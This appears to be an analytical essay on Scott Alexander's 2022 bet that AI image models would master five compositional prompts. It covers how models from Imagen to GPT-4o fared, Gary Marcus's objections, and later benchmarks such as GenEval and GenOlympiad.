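In August 2024, a reader reported in an old Astral Codex Ten comment thread that FLUX.1, a model anyone could download, consistently passed every prompt except the raven. The reader added that it drew the llama's bell correctly in only about one picture in ten, so any given set of images had roughly a one-in-three chance of failing that prompt. Even if it failed the llama, its three other passes would have been enough to win the bet. But in July 2025, another reader found that FLUX.1 failed almost all of the prompts. The two readers may have used different versions or settings, or judged the images differently.

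The claim for Google's Imagen 3 is better documented. According to Astral Codex Ten, someone on a Discord server said that a Google model had passed in September 2024, but he had not posted the evidence publicly and could not remember all the details. In December, a forum user published Imagen 3's pictures, usually four for each prompt, and counted four passes. Alexander counted three because he saw no lipstick on the fox. He agreed that the raven picture failed, since it was not stained glass.

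Three passes would have been enough to win. This time Alexander judged the images more strictly than the person making the claim. He tried to reach Chen for a ruling but got no answer, so he let the bet run to its deadline rather than declare victory on his own authority again.

### GPT-4o and Gwern's ruling

On 1 June 2025, a reader generated the final pictures with GPT-4o. Alexander gave the model's release date as May 2025, though OpenAI had introduced GPT-4o's image generation in March. Either date was early enough for the bet.

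Alexander scored it five out of five and reported that every picture had come out right on the first try. Gwern agreed that he had "clearly won", and commented on only one detail, the basketball, which looked rather orange. Gwern was willing to call it red because the whole picture had a yellow tint, and yellowish light can make a red ball look orange. Gwern cited colour constancy, the tendency to see an object's colour as stable when the light changes.

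Some Astral Codex Ten readers thought five out of five was generous. One pointed out that the dark lines in the stained glass picture often did not join up, as the metal strips between real panes must. The same reader thought the fox lacked a proper snout, but would still have given GPT-4o four. Others thought that the ball was plainly orange or that the factory looked more like an old boiler room.

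A judge who upheld all these complaints would have passed only the llama image. That standard would be harsh, since it would fail one image over a cartoon fox's nose and another because its room full of pipes was the wrong kind of industrial building. The objections to the stained glass and the ball are the most reasonable, and failing both of those images would have left three passes.

GPT-4o also had nine unused tries on each prompt. A model that got each picture right 55% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of getting all five prompts right on the first try, but it would be almost certain to win with the ten pictures per prompt that the terms allowed. The result is therefore much more secure than the earlier claims, which relied on the best picture in a set.

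Alexander later thought the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which he described as "sort of blundering about" and succeeding partly by coincidence. That fairly describes Imagen in 2022, but not DALL-E 3's pictures of cats, which were right nine times out of ten.

### Vitor's concession

On 8 July 2025, Alexander announced the result in Astral Codex Ten and asked Vitor for the $100. Vitor conceded in the comments, but he was unhappy about how Alexander had treated him in 2022. Alexander had announced victory that year without contacting him first, so Vitor "woke up one day" to hundreds of comments that treated the bet as over. He had expected them to deal with each other as peers, and came to feel like a prop for Alexander's blog. He asked Alexander to be more careful about the difference in power between himself and his readers.

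Vitor also wrote that Alexander had apologised to "a bunch of famous people" but never to him. This is not quite accurate, because the 2022 retraction included the words "Sorry to Vitor". But that brief apology appeared in a general news post and did not mention the failure to consult him.

Vitor denied that he and Alexander had agreed to substitute robots for people, and wrote that Alexander had simply done it. The surviving exchanges support Vitor, who was still proposing ways around the problem after Alexander had published the robot pictures. By 2025 the disagreement made no difference to the result, because GPT-4o had drawn people.

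Vitor admitted that he had been too pessimistic, "but not by a lot", and thought the prompts had been a little too easy. He said he would have won a bet with a two-year limit. He is probably right, since DALL-E 3's two passes were the best score in any verdict issued before June 2024 that had not been retracted.

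## What the win shows about compositionality and scaling

Marcus agreed in July 2025 that Alexander had won the bet, but denied that five correct pictures showed a general ability to build scenes from their parts. He had made much the same objection, partly on statistical grounds, when Alexander first claimed victory in 2022.

### Five prompts as a sample

In September 2022 Marcus compared the excitement over Imagen to the story of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in 1904. Hans was watching his trainer's face and posture, and stopped tapping his hoof when the trainer grew tense. Marcus thought a few correct pictures could also have a cause other than the one people assumed. He complained that Alexander had written his own five-question test, allowed ten tries at each question, run it on five models, and drawn his conclusion from the best one.

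Marcus illustrated the problem of small samples with a coin. A fair coin lands heads five times in a row once in 32 runs, but Alexander had claimed three successes out of five, and a fair coin lands heads at least three times in five flips half the time. This comparison assumes that a model with no grasp of compositionality would pass half the prompts, whereas DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion had passed none. A model that passes 10% of such prompts would pass at least three out of five less than 1% of the time, and one that passes 20% would do so 6% of the time.

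His complaint about picking the best model was stronger. If five models each pass 20% of such prompts, there is about a 26% chance that at least one passes three or more of the five. Surge's raters then reduced Imagen's score to one, which made the calculation unnecessary. Even a model with a 10% pass rate would get at least one right 41% of the time.

Alexander replied that Marcus had made some useful points about how sure to be after five examples, but he stood by his original wording that Imagen provided "some evidence that simple scaling and normal progress are enough for compositionality gains". That was a fair description of three passes but too generous for one, especially as the raters preferred DALL-E 2's pictures for two of the prompts. Marcus had warned that Imagen might have become worse at some things.

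These objections mostly don't apply to the 2025 result, because GPT-4o drew all five scenes on the first try. A model that succeeded 22% of the time on each prompt, which was DALL-E 3's overall rate, would do that about once in 2,000 attempts. GPT-4o was clearly better at scenes like these, but five successes are too few to show that it was reliable.

Marcus thought Alexander should have used Winoground, the larger test that Tristan Thrush had offered to help Google run. Each example has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model has to match each caption to its picture. People got about 90% right, while none of the models Thrush's team tested did much better than chance.

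The bet had no control like Winoground's reversed captions. Nobody asked the image models for a cat looking at a man in a top hat, so nobody checked whether swapping the roles changed the picture. However, Winoground tests whether a system can match pictures to captions, which an image model can't do without being adapted, so the test could only have supplemented the bet.

### Marcus's five characters

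In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accused Alexander of a motte and bailey, which means defending a modest claim and then acting as if it had established a more ambitious one. The modest claim was that AI would draw the five scenes, and the ambitious one was that it had mastered compositionality. Alexander had invited the charge by opening his 2025 post by saying he had bet that AI would "master image compositionality". The bet's terms did not mention mastery, and in 2022 he had explicitly declined to claim it for Imagen.

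To show that GPT-4o had not mastered compositionality, Marcus asked it to line up five figures on a stage in a set order: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had one wheel. GPT-4o also misdescribed its own pictures when Marcus asked it to find the errors.

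This prompt is much harder than any of the five in the bet. A model that drew each character correctly 80% of the time would get the whole line-up right only a third of the time, and would fail on four attempts in a row about 20% of the time. But GPT-4o made three errors in one picture, which suggests that its accuracy per character was below 80%.

The errors Marcus listed in that picture all concern the number of parts. He did not list the child carrying the donkey as an error, although it reverses the usual roles, as a horse riding an astronaut does. GPT-4o seems to have handled the kind of relation Marcus wrote about in 2022 but got the number of heads and wheels wrong. Relating parts to wholes is still a form of compositionality, so his examples do refute any claim that the model has mastered it. They don't show that the model was drawing only the usual version of a scene.

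### Could the model have learned the answers?

Marcus also raised contamination, pointing out that companies can have subcontractors make training data for any prompt that has circulated publicly.

GPT-4o might have learned from the discussion of the bet, but most of the published pictures were failures and would have been poor examples. Comments explaining that the fox should wear the lipstick could have helped a little, since GPT-4o learned from text as well as pictures. Custom-made pictures of the five scenes would have helped most, but Marcus gave no evidence that OpenAI had made any.

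In *Open Thread 390*, Alexander answered that GPT-4o could also draw new scenes of about the same difficulty. His readers had tried several. One suggested a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit wearing eyeshadow, and was convinced by the result. Another got a stained glass picture of an elephant in mascara, holding a football above its head in a waiting room while talking to a pirate. In an example from Marcus's own essay, GPT-4o correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist held a blue frisbee with a red basketball balanced on it.

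These examples make it unlikely that GPT-4o had memorised the five scenes. They do not show how often the model succeeds, because people chose which results to post and nobody counted the failures. OpenAI may also have trained the model on many odd combinations of objects. But if such training lets the model draw combinations it has never seen, the model has learned at least some of the skill that the bet was meant to test.

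### Alexander's harder prompt

Alexander said his original post on Astral Codex Ten had already dealt with Marcus's other objections. He was referring to a passage about a prompt that GPT-4o could not get quite right. The prompt asked for a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper with a headline about the bet, and a raven on the fox's shoulder with a key in its mouth. GPT-4o drew the raven on something like an extra shoulder, well away from the fox's neck.

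Alexander compared this to a person hearing a long request once and trying to hold it in working memory. He also compared it to mental arithmetic, where he thought AI systems tend to fail at about the same point as people, managing two-digit multiplication but not three-digit. He expected the problem to go away once a model could plan a picture, draw part of it, check the prompt and continue. He admitted that he could not prove this, and that the model has access to the prompt the whole time.

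In 2022 Marcus had used almost the same arithmetic to argue the opposite. Minerva, a Google model, could multiply two-digit numbers but failed with four-digit ones, and he concluded that it had no abstract idea of multiplication. The failures alone don't show which explanation is right, since a person who understands multiplication also makes mistakes without a pencil. Testing the model with the equivalent of a pencil would be more informative.

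One reader came close to trying this by using Google's Gemini to add a bird to the fox's correct shoulder and then remove the misplaced one. Two simple edits fixed the mistake from a single attempt, which fits Alexander's explanation, but a person had to notice the mistake and plan the repair.

### What the models of 2026 can draw

In April 2026 the software developer Simon Willison (2026) shared a picture made with OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0. The prompt was for a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle. The model stacked all four correctly. It also gave the astronaut gripping toes and added an unrequested road sign reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS".

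Models also now score close to the maximum on older tests. GenEval, from 2023, checks whether images made from short prompts show the right objects, numbers, colours and positions. The best score has risen from 0.61 to about 0.90. *EPIC* (2026) found signs that GenEval's automatic judge was out of date, because GPT-5.5 accepted some pictures that the judge had rejected. A high score also does not always reflect general skill. *UniEvo-VL* (2026), for instance, trains a model on prompts in GenEval's format, though it excludes the 553 test prompts.

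Its successor, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts with three to ten basic elements each. By a rough count, the bet's farmer prompt has five or six, and Alexander's fox and raven prompt has more than ten. *CAST* (2026) reports that FLUX.2-dev, a model anyone can download, scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on only 150 of the 800 prompts, and Qwen-Image-2512 on 93. Each score is an average over four pictures, so one bad picture could pull a prompt below 0.95, whereas a prompt in the bet could succeed despite nine bad pictures.

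*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) is a harder test for the strongest models, with 801 prompts intended to find the limits of current systems. One asks for 23 dice whose faces add up to 131, and another for a compass needle pointing at the setting sun. An image gets a strict pass only if it meets every requirement. The automatic marking agreed with human judges on 95% of the questions the judges checked.

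| System | All prompts | Scenes contrary to common sense | Spatial and 3D | Hidden calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 (GPT-4o's image generator) | 5.2% | 7.0% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9% | 23.0% | 18.4% | 6.5% |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 23.9% | 27.8% | 11.2% | 38.1% |
| GPT-Image-2.5, with GPT-5.6 Sol rewriting the prompts | 33.0% | 33.0% | 12.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, drawing by writing code | 37.5% | 32.2% | 28.2% | 53.3% |
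| GPT-6 Astra, drawing by writing code | 40.5% | 38.4% | 26.7% | 58.4% |

These scores are a poor guide to how models handle ordinary requests, because Hu and colleagues chose prompts that are difficult for current models. But they do show that people could ask for much more than the model that won the bet could produce. OpenAI's score almost tripled between GPT-Image-1 and GPT-Image-2.5.

The results with rewritten prompts partly support Alexander's explanation. When GPT-5.6 Sol worked out the details before GPT-Image-2.5 drew the image, the strict score more than doubled. Most of the benefit came on prompts where a model could do the reasoning in words, such as choosing which numbers the dice should show. The strict score fell on spatial prompts, so the failures come from the image model's trouble carrying out a plan as well as from unclear or unfinished plans.

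### The bet that Marcus offered

Marcus ended his essay by offering Alexander another bet. He predicted that people would have no trouble finding failures of compositionality even in late 2027, and he blamed built-in limits of large language models. Alexander had ended his own post by inviting people who disagreed to bet with him, but his reply to Marcus did not mention the offer, and there is no sign that he took it up.

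Alexander had little reason to accept Marcus's offer. He had declined a similar one on GPT-4 because he expected to lose, and his own post already contained a failure of the kind Marcus meant. Based on the 2026 scores, Marcus would be the favourite, though a year of progress remains and they would have to agree on what counts as "easy".

A win for Marcus would not show that his explanation was right. Failures could persist because image models generate pictures without a step to check the result, or because developers care more about attractive pictures than about five-legged dogs. A bet on how fast the failure rate falls, using new prompts that neither man chose, would be more informative.

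### How each model used the prompt

GPT-4o's success supports scaling only if the improvement came from size. The models people tried on the five prompts also differed in design, especially in how they turned a prompt into a picture.

DALL-E 2 relied on CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP summarised the prompt as a single list of numbers. A second network converted this into a similar summary of a picture, and a third drew the picture by diffusion, starting with random noise and removing it step by step. In training, CLIP could usually pick the right caption without learning word order, because most of the wrong captions described something unrelated. In its paper on DALL-E 2, OpenAI reported that the model was worse than an earlier one, GLIDE, at giving two cubes the right colours, and suggested that CLIP's summary was the cause.

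Google's Imagen also used diffusion, but its text encoder came from T5, a large language model trained only on text. Google did not adjust this encoder while training the rest of the system. The encoder produced a separate list of numbers for each piece of the prompt, and the drawing network could use all of them. Google found that enlarging the text encoder improved the pictures more than enlarging the drawing network. This supports Alexander's guess that a better language model would help. The finding is also partly about size, although replacing CLIP with T5 was a change of design.

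Parti, Google's other model, represented a picture as a series of tokens, or small coded pieces, instead of using diffusion. It predicted the tokens one after another from the prompt, much as a translation system produces a sentence. Google trained versions with between 350 million and 20 billion parameters, and the larger ones followed prompts better. Because the basic design stayed the same, this comparison is the clearest evidence for scaling among these models. But Parti passed only two of Alexander's prompts, even by his own generous marking.

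For DALL-E 3, OpenAI improved the training captions. Captions on the web often name the main subject of a picture but leave out its colour or what is beside it. OpenAI built a system to write detailed captions and used them for 95% of the training examples. In a comparison of otherwise similar models, those trained on the new captions followed prompts better. OpenAI also had GPT-4 expand users' short prompts before DALL-E 3 drew them. OpenAI acknowledged that DALL-E 3 was still unreliable at placing objects, because the captioning system often got positions wrong.

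In GPT-4o, the network that reads the conversation also generates the picture, instead of passing the prompt to a separate image model. Willison quotes the programmer Max Woolf, who explains that it produces tokens the same way ChatGPT produces text, then decodes them into an image. Google's Nano Banana works similarly and uses 1,290 tokens per picture. Parti had already generated images from tokens in 2022, so tokens alone cannot explain the improvement. GPT-4o's much stronger language ability is a likelier cause, but OpenAI has not published the model's size or enough about its training to separate the effect of language ability from that of using tokens.

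### Scaling and normal progress

Alexander was much better at predicting that the faults would soon be fixed than at predicting how. In June 2022 he predicted that DALL-E 3 would be a bigger but "basically no different" model. It arrived on time, but it was trained on a new kind of data and passed only two prompts. The model that passed all of them had a substantially different design.

By September 2022 Alexander was crediting "simple scaling and normal progress". This claim is easier to defend, because better captions and a new text encoder both count as normal progress. It is also weaker, because Marcus could accept that engineers would keep improving these systems and still doubt that size alone would be enough.

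Size did contribute indirectly. Imagen benefited from a large language model, DALL-E 3 from an AI system that could describe pictures in detail, and GPT-4o from being part of a leading chatbot. To measure the effect of size separately, researchers need models that differ in little else. Hu and colleagues tested three sizes of an open model called Sana. The strict scores were 1.2% with 0.6 billion parameters, 1.4% with 1.6 billion and 1.0% with 4.8 billion. Scores did not improve with an eightfold increase in size, but the prompts were so hard for all three models that the test could easily have missed a real improvement.

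The results also do not support Marcus's proposal to add symbols. As far as their developers have disclosed, neither DALL-E 3 nor GPT-4o has a hand-built component for parsing grammar. They improved within deep learning, through better data and closer links between language and pictures.

Marcus could find some encouragement in the systems that draw by writing code, since a program is a set of explicit symbolic instructions. GPT-6 Astra beat every image model on GenOlympiad this way, although its pictures were less attractive. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.5% when it wrote code and 33.0% when it only rewrote prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, which scored 14.9% without help. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from Sol's reasoning rather than from the use of code. Code can specify exactly where each object goes, and its clearest advantage was on spatial prompts, where it scored 28.2% against 12.5%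 for the rewritten prompts.

None of these tests shows whether a network such as GPT-4o has developed something like a symbolic system. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* points out that most benchmarks measure only how systematically a model behaves. To answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, researchers would have to examine how the network keeps track of which animal is wearing the lipstick, as well as whether it draws the lipstick in the right place.
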